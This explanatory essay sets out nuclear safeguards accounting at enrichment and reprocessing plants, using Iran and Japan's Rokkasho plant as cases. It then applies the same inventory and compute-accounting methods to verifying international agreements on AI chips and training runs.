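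The position was the same in late 2026. In a confidential report of November 13, the IAEA called the lack of information a matter of proliferation concern and said it was ready to resume its work at short notice. Inspectors should normally verify such material every month. Iran told the Agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the US president was threatening further attacks (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). It also said it remained committed to resuming safeguards when conditions allowed.

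The United States, Britain, France and Germany rejected this at an IAEA board meeting on November 19. They cited the Agency's head, Rafael Grossi, as saying that there was no technical reason why inspectors could not reach the bombed sites. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the inspectors' only inspections in Iran in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant.

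The IAEA lacks even an opening inventory for a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran declared on June 12, 2025. Inspectors were due to visit the next day, when the bombing began. The IAEA does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

If inspectors return and find the containers of highly enriched uranium intact, they can count and weigh them, measure the enrichment, and compare the total with 440.9 kg. That would be much easier than closing the balance of a running plant. If some containers have burst, Iran will have to declare the losses, and inspectors will have to check the claim by measuring uranium scattered through rubble. The uncertainty could then be as large as it was for the gloveboxes at Tokai.

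Inspectors will not be able to resolve some gaps, whatever they find. Iran removed the IAEA's monitoring equipment in 2022, and the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) reports that the Agency has lost knowledge of the country's stocks of uranium ore concentrate, the raw material for enrichment, and cannot restore it. Inspectors can measure whatever concentrate Iran shows them, but they have no independent record of how much there should be.

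## Covering losses too small for measurement to show

At the example plant, material accounting cannot reliably detect a theft of 8 kg of plutonium because the balance uncertainty is 27 to 80 kg. Inspectors therefore also look for signs of the removal. A diverter has to open a container or tap a pipe, get the plutonium out of the building, and process it somewhere. The IAEA watches for each of these steps with measures that do not require knowing the total amount in the plant.

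### Seals and cameras

Seals let inspectors keep relying on an earlier measurement. Inspectors measure a can of plutonium oxide, close it with a seal that has a unique mark, and record the measurement and the mark. If the seal and the can are intact a year later, the can still holds what they measured. In the earlier example of a store with 200 cans, inspectors had to check 105 to be 95% sure of finding at least one of four empty cans. With sound seals on every can, they could check the seals and remeasure only a few cans.

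A seal also preserves any mistake in the original measurement. If inspectors find a broken seal, they have to measure the can again, because they no longer know what it holds. Staff may have had to open the can, so a broken seal does not prove theft.

Cameras cover places that material has to pass through. Kuperman and colleagues report that some reprocessing plants have cameras over the spent fuel pool and the route to the cell where machines chop up the fuel. These plants also have seals on tanks of plutonium nitrate solution. The cameras are especially useful at the start of the process, where they can show whether every assembly went into the cell, because nobody has measured the plutonium in the fuel at that point.

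Cameras and seals are less useful inside the process. Kuperman and colleagues point out that these measures cannot cover many parts of a reprocessing plant because it has so many pipes, valves, pumps and tanks. A camera also would not show what was flowing through a pipe.

Inspectors can instead watch the routes by which material could leave. Most of the early process takes place behind thick concrete, which protects staff from radiation and has few openings. Watching these is practical if inspectors know about all of them. This works less well near the end of the process, where the purified plutonium is far less radioactive and staff handle it in gloveboxes.

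### Checking the design of the plant

To find out where material could leave, inspectors compare the building with the drawings that the state must give the IAEA. The best time to do this is during construction, when they can follow each pipe from end to end. Once the plant has processed spent fuel, radiation keeps people out of many rooms.

Design verification can rule out a hidden pipe from a plutonium tank to an unknown room. Someone could still misuse a declared pipe, but verification shows how much that pipe could carry. After the final evaporator, 8 kg of plutonium is dissolved in about 35 litres of solution. Removing it through a sampling line in 10-millilitre vials would take about 3,500 vials. A waste line could carry the same amount in minutes, so inspectors have more reason to monitor it.

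The result is valid only until someone changes the plant, so inspectors have to return after every major modification. They also need permission to look, and in 2004 Brazil hid large parts of its Resende enrichment plant behind walls and coverings to protect commercial secrets. Inspectors could visit only after months of negotiation. Designers can avoid some of these disputes by agreeing with the IAEA on sensors and inspection routes before building starts, an approach called safeguards by design.

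### Monitoring tanks continuously

In process monitoring, instruments record the level, density and temperature of the liquid in the main tanks every few minutes. Software then matches each fall in one tank with a rise in another. Inspectors look for changes that have no match and for transfers the operator did not declare.

Suppose the example plant moves a batch of 30,000 litres, containing 60 kg of plutonium, from the input tank to the next one. If both tanks meet the IAEA's target values for new plants, the difference between the two volume readings has a standard deviation of about 47 litres, or 95 g of plutonium. At this concentration, 8 kg of plutonium takes up 4,000 litres, so a diverter who drained off that much at once would leave an obvious difference between the readings. Replacing the missing liquid with plain acid would restore the level but lower the density, which the instruments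 can measure to within about 0.1%.

A diverter could instead take 30 litres from each of the year's 133 batches. Each theft would be smaller than the usual difference between the tanks, but together they would total 8 kg. Process monitoring is good at detecting sudden removals but, like frequent balances, poor at detecting small, steady ones. It does force the diverter to tap the pipe 133 times, which creates more chances for cameras to record the thefts or visiting inspectors to see them.

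Inspectors also have to make use of the data. When THORP leaked for eight months, Euratom reportedly ran its own statistical tests on the plant's process data, yet it did not detect the leak. Inspectors also need their own sensors, or signals that the operator cannot alter, because a state willing to falsify its accounts could falsify tank readings too.

### Inspections at random times

If inspectors always come on the first Monday of the month, a diverter can remove any temporary pipe before they arrive. In a short-notice random inspection, the operator learns of the visit only hours before it begins.

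The chance of catching a diverter depends on how long the evidence stays visible. Suppose inspectors visit on 12 of the plant's 200 working days, chosen at random, and always recognize the evidence if it is there.

| Days on which evidence is visible | Chance that at least one visit falls on such a day |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6% |
| 10 | 47% |
| 40 | 94% |

Random visits are most effective against long-running thefts, which are the hardest to find by measurement. The figures are upper limits on the chance of detection, because inspectors may miss a hidden valve. If inspectors have a 50% chance of noticing the evidence on each visit, the 94% falls to about 73%.

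Random inspections can also save money. Shirley Johnson, the former head of the Rokkasho project, proposed them in a 2009 report for the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts. Inspectors would make random visits, instead of being present continuously, at commercial plants already operating in nuclear-armed states. These plants would come under inspection if governments agreed a treaty to end the production of material for weapons. The IAEA would have to accept slower detection.

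### Looking at the whole state

A state that has diverted plutonium still needs somewhere to turn it into a weapon, so under the state-level approach the IAEA also looks for signs of undeclared facilities.

The IAEA's legal powers for this search come mainly from the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement it introduced in 1997. In states that accept the protocol, inspectors can visit more places to check for undeclared material and activities. In other states, the IAEA can still ask for a special inspection of a suspicious site. If the state refuses, the IAEA can only refer the matter to the UN Security Council.

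The Office of Technology Assessment stressed that the IAEA is not an intelligence organization. It depends partly on what its member states choose to share. Before 1991 the IAEA missed Iraq's secret weapon programme, parts of which were close to sites it was inspecting, but in 1992 its investigation in North Korea revealed that the government was hiding how much nuclear material it had produced.

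This search is better suited to low-enriched uranium than to separated plutonium. To make a bomb from low-enriched uranium, a state must use a secret enrichment plant or misuse a declared one, and both take time. In 2012 analysts estimated that Iran would need at least two months to enrich enough uranium for a weapon at its declared plants, which inspectors were visiting about every two weeks. The IAEA estimates that converting plutonium oxide to metal takes one to three weeks, and the workshop could be small. According to Kuperman and colleagues, a state could also use the oxide directly in a less efficient weapon.

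Searching for secret state facilities does little to stop an employee who steals plutonium to sell. The IAEA has no formal authority over that threat. National authorities have to protect against it with staff vetting, guards and radiation detectors at the exits.

### Why the layers do not add up to one probability

If the layers worked independently and inspectors knew how well each one performed, combining them would be simple. For a given way of removing material:

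chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃) …

Here p₁, p₂ and so on are the detection probabilities of the individual layers. The table uses invented values.

| Way of removing 8 kg | Seals and cameras | Process monitoring | Random inspections | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed cans from the store | 90% | 0% | 20% | 92% |
| One large withdrawal from a tank | 10% | 90% | 20% | 93% |
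| Small amounts from gloveboxes all year | 10% | 10% | 50% | 60% |

The average of the combined figures is about 81%, but a well-informed diverter would choose the gloveboxes, so inspectors can guarantee only 60%. Even that guarantee holds only if the table lists every possible method.

The real probabilities are unknown. Staff can find an instrument's error by measuring a standard many times, but nobody has a long record of real diversions showing how often cameras caught them. The IAEA could ask a team to attempt mock thefts, although the results would apply only to the methods the team tried.

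The layers may also fail together. Two layers that each detect a theft 80% of the time would both miss it only 4% of the time if they failed independently. If half of each layer's failures instead had a common cause, such as a power cut that disables the cameras and the tank sensors at once, both would miss it about 11% of the time. A state that runs the plant can arrange a power cut, so independence is least likely when the state itself is taking the material, which is the case that matters most.

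For these reasons, the Office of Technology Assessment concluded that any safeguards system necessarily involves some subjectivity. Inspectors can never definitively establish compliance, though they may be able to prove a violation.

### The Rokkasho plant

Japan's reprocessing plant at Rokkasho is the main test of this combination of measures. It is designed to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel and separate 6.6 tonnes of plutonium a year, according to the electricity companies' figures in *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, 25 years behind schedule, delayed again* (Takubo and von Hippel, 2023). That much plutonium is 825 significant quantities.

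In the 1990s the IAEA, Japan and other countries began developing a safeguards system for the plant while it was being designed and built. Inspectors therefore had the access they needed to check the design and install equipment, which they would not have had at an operating plant. Kuperman and colleagues nevertheless argue that cost and convenience led to questionable compromises.

Their main example is the laboratory at Rokkasho. The IAEA does not have its own there, and they say that sharing one with the operator creates an opportunity for tampering. The IAEA in fact shares the laboratory with Japan's national inspectorate, which is somewhat better, but the building is on the operator's site. If the state itself were diverting material, the inspectorate's involvement would offer little protection. Inspectors can reduce the risk by sending some randomly chosen samples to the IAEA's own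 laboratories in Austria.

Another weakness is the system that monitors plutonium in the process equipment. It measures fairly pure mixtures of plutonium and uranium, and Kuperman and colleagues cite a 2007 conference paper that put its total uncertainty at 6%. If that is one standard deviation, the system could detect a loss of 8 kg with 95% probability only when the equipment held about 40 kg or less. With 100 kg in the equipment, the probability would be 38%.

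The 6% figure may understate how well the system can detect a sudden loss. If part of the error is a constant bias, it affects today's and tomorrow's readings equally and largely cancels when inspectors compare them. It would still distort the total in the yearly balance.

In a 2009 report, Johnson gave the balance uncertainty at full capacity as 80 kg and said that inspectors could use random visits to carry out many of the additional measures needed. Kuperman and colleagues objected in 2014 that these measures were not yet in place. Johnson and other members of the team that designed the Rokkasho system had written that the most important factor in its success was full cooperation between the IAEA, the state and the operator. A system that relies on such cooperation suits Japan but is poorly suited to a country that inspectors distrust.

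The plant has still not opened. Construction began in 1993 and was supposed to finish in 1997. According to Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026), the operator has postponed completion 27 times, most recently to the end of March 2027. In May 2026 the governor of Aomori Prefecture, where the plant is, said completion would "definitely be delayed" again, while the national government said the deadline had not changed.

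On June 8 the operator finished explaining its design to the nuclear regulator, more than six months late. Saitama Shimbun's *再処理審査で原燃説明終了* (2026) reported that the operator expected to need another three to four months to prepare an amended application, and that the end of the review was not in sight. In September a Japan Times article, reposted by nuclear-news as *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026), still said Japan's reprocessing policy lacked a clear path forward.

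The delays create more work for inspectors. Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited's *再処理工場のしゅん工に向けた進捗状況（2026年7月28日時点）* (2026), a progress report by the operator, lists further work to protect the plant against tornadoes, fires, floods and severe accidents. The schedule also includes connecting new equipment to old. Inspectors will have to check that these changes have not opened new routes for material to leave the process. The company also plans to start treating solutions and liquid waste before the plant is complete, so some monitoring will have to work before the plant starts chopping new fuel.

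Once the plant opens, the operator plans to increase its throughput gradually, from 70 tonnes of fuel in the second half of fiscal year 2027 to 400 tonnes a year in fiscal 2030, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026). The table applies the IAEA's expected uncertainty of 1% to the planned amounts of plutonium, with a 5% false alarm probability.

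| Period | Plutonium separated | Balance uncertainty | Loss detected with 95% probability | Chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2027 | 600 kg | 6 kg | 20 kg | 38% |
| Fiscal 2030 | 3,200 kg | 32 kg | 105 kg | 8% |
| At design capacity | 6,600 kg | 66 kg | 217 kg | 6% |

The first row is probably optimistic, because errors from material left in the equipment do not shrink with throughput. Even so, accountancy will be strongest in the first year or two. Inspectors could use that time to learn how the tanks normally behave, and so establish the loss-free baseline that the best tests for gradual losses require.

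### Whether such plants should be built

Kuperman and colleagues object to relaxing checks at declared plants. They say the IAEA began doing so partly to save money and partly to encourage states to sign the Additional Protocol. By 2010, 47 states were under this arrangement, known as integrated safeguards. The critics welcome less predictable inspections and the search for secret plants, but not as a substitute for accounting.

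The Office of Technology Assessment warned in 1995 that the IAEA could not take on more work without losing effectiveness, because its member states had allowed its budget no real growth since 1985. An inspector who spends a week recounting low-enriched fuel in a well-understood country could use that time to look for a hidden enrichment plant elsewhere. Shifting effort this way is sensible for low-enriched uranium, but it is much harder to justify at a plant that separates plutonium, because a diverter there has so little left to do before making a weapon.

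Defenders reply that a diverter has to defeat several layers at once and still needs a hidden place to make a weapon. The risk of being caught at any stage may deter a state even if no single layer is reliable. But this argument leaves unclear how high that risk is. In 1995 the Office of Technology Assessment found that the IAEA had been unable to show that it could safeguard a plant as large as Rokkasho.

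The critics want a halt to building such plants. One reply is that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes a right to peaceful nuclear energy, and the IAEA's job is to verify how states use their plants, not to license them. Another is that halting construction of declared plants would not stop a state from building a secret one.

Another argument against new reprocessing plants is that a state could stockpile material in a civil programme and then withdraw from the safeguards agreement, which, as the Office of Technology Assessment noted, safeguards cannot prevent. With a year's output from Rokkasho, such a state would have enough plutonium for hundreds of weapons, and perfect accounts would only confirm the amount. Better instruments would answer the critics' argument about undetected losses, but they would not reduce the risk of withdrawal.

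The alternative is to leave the plutonium in intact spent fuel assemblies, which inspectors can count. Japan would then have to store the fuel and eventually dispose of it. It would still need a disposal site if it reprocessed the fuel, because reprocessing produces high-level waste. Japan has not yet chosen a site for that waste either.

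## Keeping an inventory of AI chips

Some proposed agreements on artificial intelligence would have inspectors count AI chips much as they count fuel assemblies. Companies train and run AI models on these specialized processors. Training the largest models takes tens of thousands of them for weeks or months, so an agreement that limits such training could track who holds enough chips to do it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals, of which seven include a registry of chip locations and six include tracking of chip production.

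Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect chip tracking to be more reliable than searching for secret data centers. Such data centers may be hard to find, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites. The chips also come from a narrow supply chain that inspectors could monitor.

### The chip balance

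The balance has the same form as the MUF:

chips unaccounted for = (opening stock + chips made or imported − chips exported or scrapped) − chips found

For an imaginary country, a year's balance might be:

| Entry for the year | Chips |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | 400,000 |
| Made or imported | + 150,000 |
| Exported | − 20,000 |
| Scrapped | − 10,000 |
| Book inventory | 520,000 |
| Found by inspectors | − 515,000 |
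| **Unaccounted for** | **5,000** |

Chips are discrete objects that can carry serial numbers, so keeping an inventory of them is item accounting. As with fuel assemblies, someone has to explain any gap between the register and the count. If 5,000 chips are missing and the register lists serial numbers, inspectors also know which chips they are and who last held them.

However, a balance of zero does not prove that every chip is on the register. Suppose the country leaves 50,000 chips out of its opening declaration and hides them during the count. Both the book inventory and the number found are then 50,000 too low, so the gap between them does not change. Inspectors can discover the omission only by comparing the declaration with outside evidence, such as the chipmakers' sales records.

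### How many chips a threshold run needs

The counterpart of a significant quantity is the number of chips needed for a threshold run, the smallest training run that an agreement would have to detect. The examples here assume a run of 10^26 arithmetic operations on Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip that first shipped in 2022.

The research group Epoch AI gives the H100's speed as 1,979 trillion operations a second for 8-bit numbers, in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. With the 16-bit numbers that developers have commonly used for training, the chip runs at half that speed, about 989 trillion. Chips also spend time waiting for data, so the calculation assumes that they achieve 40% of this speed over 90 days:

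operations per chip = 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3.08 × 10^21

chips needed = 10^26 / (3.08 × 10^21) ≈ 32,500

| Size of training run | H100s needed for 90 days | H100s needed for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | 325 | 80 |
| 10^25 operations | 3,250 | 800 |
| 10^26 operations | 32,500 | 8,000 |
| 10^27 operations | 325,000 | 80,000 |

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, four of which would ban training above a set number of operations. The limit is 10^24 in one, 10^25 in another and 10^27 in the other two. Under the strictest limit, inspectors would have to notice a loss of chips a thousand times smaller than under the loosest.

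The number of chips needed is less fixed than the 8 kg figure for plutonium. A developer willing to take a year could complete a run of 10^26 operations with about 8,000 chips, and training with 8-bit numbers at the same efficiency would halve that number. Newer chips are also faster, so analysts convert chip counts into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same combined speed. A register would therefore have to record each chip's model as well as its serial number.

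### Where the records go wrong

Errors in a chip balance come from missing or false records. The first problem is chips sold before the register began, because owners may have resold them, moved them abroad or thrown them away without telling the maker. Some of the companies that bought them may no longer exist.

Failed chips cause errors even when everyone is honest. Suppose 3% of a country's 500,000 chips fail each year and suppliers replace them. If clerks record the 15,000 replacements but not the failures, the books show 15,000 chips too many, almost half a threshold run. If they record neither, the total is right but 15,000 serial numbers are wrong. A diverter could also report working chips as broken, so inspectors would need to see the broken chips or watch the operator destroy them.

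Exports can go unrecorded in the same way. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI considers this consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The discrepancy resembles a shipper/receiver difference in nuclear accounting, but serial numbers would make it much easier to resolve. If both countries kept registers, a chip whose export was not recorded would appear in both, and inspectors could ask how it had moved. This would work only if the receiving country registered the chips it imported.

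Counting the racks again would correct none of these mistakes.

### A real balance that did not close

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company with data centers in Malaysia, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, according to press reports quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Nvidia cataloged equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips at the company's sites. The gap of about 50,000 chips amounts to about 111,000 H100-equivalents, because most of the missing chips seem to be newer models. That would be enough for three threshold runs at once.

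The missing chips may have gone to China, or they may have been in storage, in transit or at sites that Nvidia did not visit. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none were smuggled. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee on December 3, 2026, that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China, though Megaspeed had blocked some attempts to inspect (The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026)).

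Even the list of deliveries is in doubt. *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says* (The News International, 2026) reports Huang's testimony that Nvidia stopped supplying Megaspeed in June 2025 because Megaspeed resisted inspections. Yet *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg found $787 million of later imports. Both accounts could be true if other companies sold Megaspeed the chips, since Nvidia was reportedly not its only supplier. A register based only on Nvidia's direct sales would then have missed those deliveries.

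At the same hearing, Huang acknowledged that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips. PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026) reports that Huang called the supply chain "very complicated", because Nvidia sells chips to other companies, which build them into computers. Nvidia's records may therefore show who first bought a chip but not who has it now.

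Records can give investigators a place to start tracing AI chips, but someone first has to find the chips, as a recent case shows. In November 2026 the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte investigated reports that a rack it had built, a model that holds 72 of Nvidia's advanced chips, was in a Shanghai data center (Deccan Chronicle's *Taiwan's Gigabyte Probes Reports About Nvidia Server Found in China* (2026)). Gigabyte said the equipment had originally gone to Malaysia, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026).

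### How many chips exist

Most chipmakers do not publish exact sales, so outside analysts have to estimate the world's stock of AI chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes this estimate for Nvidia, the largest seller. The group takes Nvidia's quarterly revenue from AI computing hardware, splits it among chip models using the company's comments to investors, and divides each model's share by its estimated price.

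The result depends heavily on the price. At $25,000 a chip, $100 billion of revenue represents 4 million chips, but at $30,000 it represents 3.3 million. Epoch AI could check its model when Huang disclosed that Nvidia had shipped 3 million Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025. The model gave 2.54 million. The difference of 460,000 chips is 14 times the number in a threshold run, even before allowing for Blackwell's higher speed. Nvidia's own shipping records should be far more accurate, so an agreement would have to give inspectors access to them.

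Bookkeeping errors can be just as large. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from its figure for "other" owners. The error had inflated the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5% (Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026)).

Koopmanschap and Barten use a world total of 20.2 million chips, which appears to be Epoch AI's figure in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI could attribute 15.7 million of these to specific owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for, enough for about 30 threshold runs. Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch AI's catalog of large data centers covers only 15% of the total, although it does not try to include smaller sites.

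A threshold run needs about 0.16% of this stock. At the example reprocessing plant, one significant quantity is 0.1% of the yearly throughput, so the two systems need similar relative accuracy. That accuracy is possible in principle for chips, but the register has to keep up with rapid growth in the stock. Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's own AI chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

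### How many chips have been smuggled

In April 2026 Epoch AI combined two methods to estimate that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The first starts with chips that prosecutors or journalists say went missing or left legitimate supply chains. These add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduces the figure to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then scales it up to account for undiscovered cases. It assumes, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, that investigators have detected between 10% and 80% of the total, most likely about 25%.

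The second method is based on the market inside China. It multiplies the estimated number of sellers in 2024 (38 to 150) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (about 200 to 12,000), then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports.

Epoch AI compares its results with an estimate by Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk. The last column divides each figure by 32,500.

| Estimate of chips smuggled through 2025 | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Threshold runs |
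|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, from diverted chips | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million | 16 (6–49) |
| Epoch AI, from resale in China | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million | 22 (7–71) |
| Epoch AI, combined | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million | 20 (9–49) |
| ChinaTalk | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | 14 (6–40) |

The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it appears, because Zakaria's figure and Epoch AI's resale method both build on earlier work by the think tank CNAS (2025), which estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, most likely about 140,000. Two cases, Megaspeed and an indictment of employees of the server maker Supermicro, also account for almost 90% of the diverted chips in Epoch AI's list. The indictment alleges that the employees diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers but specifies only $510 million worth as having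 reached China.

Some evidence points to a higher total. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, counted only chips named in the records it could find from a six-month period and concluded that its findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume.

The low end of Epoch AI's combined range would be enough for nine threshold runs, and the high end would be enough for about 40 more. An inspector relying on such estimates could not tell whether another run's worth of chips was missing.

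However, these figures do not measure how many chips could be used for a secret run. Many sales in China were of a few hundred chips or fewer, so a developer would have to gather or connect many such lots. Smuggled chips also may not be hidden from China's government. Selling them is legal within China, so if China joined an agreement, their owners could declare them without admitting to a crime there. An amnesty for past imports might therefore improve the opening inventory more than further investigation would.

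### Registries, inspections and location checks

Scher and Thiergart propose first locating the chips through declarations and inspections, then monitoring them continuously. New chips could be registered at the factory.

Tracking new chips is the easier part. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and that only three companies make the high-speed memory these processors need. They consider it technically feasible today to track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored site. But they did not examine legal or commercial obstacles, which may be harder to overcome. Fortune (2025) reported that in March 2025 Malaysia's trade minister said the United States had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips and that it planned tighter rules. Nvidia began selling the type of rack found in Shanghai only in mid-2025, so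 the rack must have passed through Malaysia after that request.

Inspectors could also start visiting data centers immediately if governments let them in. They would count the chips, compare serial numbers, and install cameras to show whether anyone removes equipment. At large sites they could check a random sample, as nuclear inspectors do with cans of plutonium. They would have to count chips at different sites at the same time or seal the racks so that an owner couldn't show them the same chips twice.

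A single visit offers little protection. Epoch AI's list of alleged smuggling includes a $120 million order for 2,400 chips that was large enough to trigger an on-site inspection by Nvidia. A seller's inspection rights can also be weak. When Megaspeed resisted inspection, Nvidia's main sanction was to stop selling to it. A treaty could make refusing an inspection a violation in itself.

Location checks would show roughly where each chip is. A server at a known place sends a message, the chip sends back a reply signed with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 5 milliseconds must come from within 750 km. A chip in Shanghai would need at least 25 milliseconds to answer a server in Kuala Lumpur, roughly 3,800 km away. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never closer.

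This method would avoid giving foreign inspectors access to the building, but it is less ready for use than inspection. Scher and Thiergart say it would need new chips, or a second processor added to existing ones, and probably better protection against tampering. Anyone who extracted a chip's key could have another device respond from the approved location. A chip that does not respond may be broken, switched off or stolen, so someone would still have to check in person.

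### Finding chips that nobody declared

None of these measures can find a chip that was never on the register. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats hidden data centers and scattered collections of chips as a separate problem from checking known sites.

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably spot data centers that draw more than 10 megawatts, roughly the power needed for 10,000 H100s. Such sites can usually be identified by their cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-meter container. An ordinary data center with 32,500 chips should therefore be detectable from space, but ten sites with 3,250 each might not be. If the owner tries to conceal the site, Koopmanschap and Barten think that even one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents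 could escape detection.

Large hidden sites need staff, which gives inspectors another source of evidence. Baker and colleagues suggest whistleblower programs, interviews and intelligence work, which need relatively little new technology. The effectiveness of these methods is uncertain because it depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are.

### How far an agreement could rely on the count

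A chip inventory can become more complete over time, which is the best argument for keeping one. Epoch AI puts the typical working life of an AI chip at three to six years. If every new chip were registered, most of the unregistered ones would wear out within about six years, although an owner might keep some running longer. Unregistered plutonium, by contrast, remains usable for thousands of years.

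In the meantime, an unregistered stock of a million H100-equivalents could support many threshold runs, and a perfect record of new chips would not reduce that stock. An agreement that relied on the inventory alone would therefore be weakest in its first years. Even a complete inventory does not show what the registered chips were used for.

The threshold is also likely to fall. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a dangerous capability. If the requirement fell tenfold, a run that once took 32,500 chips would take 3,250, and an inventory accurate enough to detect the loss of 32,500 chips might miss the loss of 3,250. They expect the search for hidden sites to fail before the tracking of new chips does. This favors starting a register early, while a dangerous run still needs enough chips that their absence would be noticed.

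## Accounting for the computation done on the chips

A register of AI chips records who has them but not what the chips are used for. The same 32,500 chips could spend 90 days answering customers' questions or doing a forbidden training run. Inspectors could use compute accounting to tell the difference. They would add up the computation that operators have declared and inspectors have verified, subtract it from the amount the chips could have done, and check whether the remainder is large enough for a threshold run.

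Scher and Thiergart outlined this method, and in 2025 Baker and colleagues examined how inspectors might carry it out. They chose to count computation because the other inputs to AI are harder to track. Data and algorithms take up almost no physical space, and electricity and cooling water have many other uses. In 2026 several groups proposed similar accounting for individual AI companies.

### A balance for a million chips

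The account is simplest in chip-hours:

unaccounted chip-hours = (number of chips × hours in the period) − verified uses

Suppose a country has one million H100s. In a year they could supply 8,760 million chip-hours, and inspectors verify the uses below.

| Entry for the year | Chip-hours (millions) |
|---|---|
| Available | 8,760 |
| Training and research | − 3,000 |
| Answering users' requests | − 5,040 |
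| Idle | − 610 |
| **Unaccounted for** | **110** |

A threshold run takes 32,500 H100s for 90 days, or about 70 million chip-hours, which is 0.8% of the year's total. The 110 million unaccounted chip-hours would be enough for one and a half such runs, but like a MUF, they may consist entirely of errors in the other entries.

### Where the errors come from

Inspectors can establish the available chip-hours fairly easily if the register is complete. Working out how many chip-hours the declared work took is harder. An operator declares a training run as a number of operations, which inspectors have to convert:

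chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × share of peak speed achieved)

With 16-bit numbers, an H100's peak is about 3.56 × 10^18 operations an hour. For a declared run of 10^25 operations, the result depends heavily on the share of peak speed:

| Share of peak speed | Chip-hours accounted for |
|---|---|
| 30% | 9.4 million |
| 40% | 7.0 million |
| 50% | 5.6 million |

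Baker and colleagues report that the share ranges from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. Around 50% is common in training. If inspectors assume 40% and the operator secretly achieves 50%, the operator gains 1.4 million chip-hours for other work. An honest operator who achieves only 40% when inspectors assume 50% cannot explain the same number of chip-hours. Baker and colleagues suggest assuming a high but achievable share and giving honest operators technical help to reach it.

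For a whole country, even a tiny error matters. If inspectors assume a share of 40% for the 3,000 million chip-hours of training and research in the example, and the true share is 41%, operators finish the declared work with 73 million chip-hours to spare, slightly more than a threshold run requires.

The number format can cause a larger error. An operator who declares 16-bit training but uses 8-bit numbers could finish in half the time. Inspectors might notice, because the format affects the chip's power use and how it rounds results.

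Chips also repeat calculations. During training, a chip uses its intermediate results again to calculate how to adjust the model. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often have the chip discard some and recalculate them. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a declared run of 10^25 operations for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25.

This matters if inspectors measure the operations that chips perform instead of counting chip-hours. If they accept 1.5 operations for every declared one, an operator who avoids repetition can hide 0.5 × 10^25 operations in each declared run of 10^25, and 20 such runs would hide a threshold run. If they accept only one operation for every declared one, a third of the computation of an honest operator who uses repetition is unexplained. Inspectors could ban repetition, but that would make training considerably less efficient. Measuring operations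 works better for chips that answer users' requests, which normally involves no such repetition.

To measure operations from outside, inspectors would record each chip's energy use and multiply it by the number of operations the chip performs per unit of energy. That number varies with the type of work, the chip's clock speed and the cooling. When Meta trained its Llama 3 models, training speed varied by 1–2% with the time of day. In the example, 1–2% of the chip-hours equals one to two and a half threshold runs, although inspectors could correct for much of a regular daily pattern.

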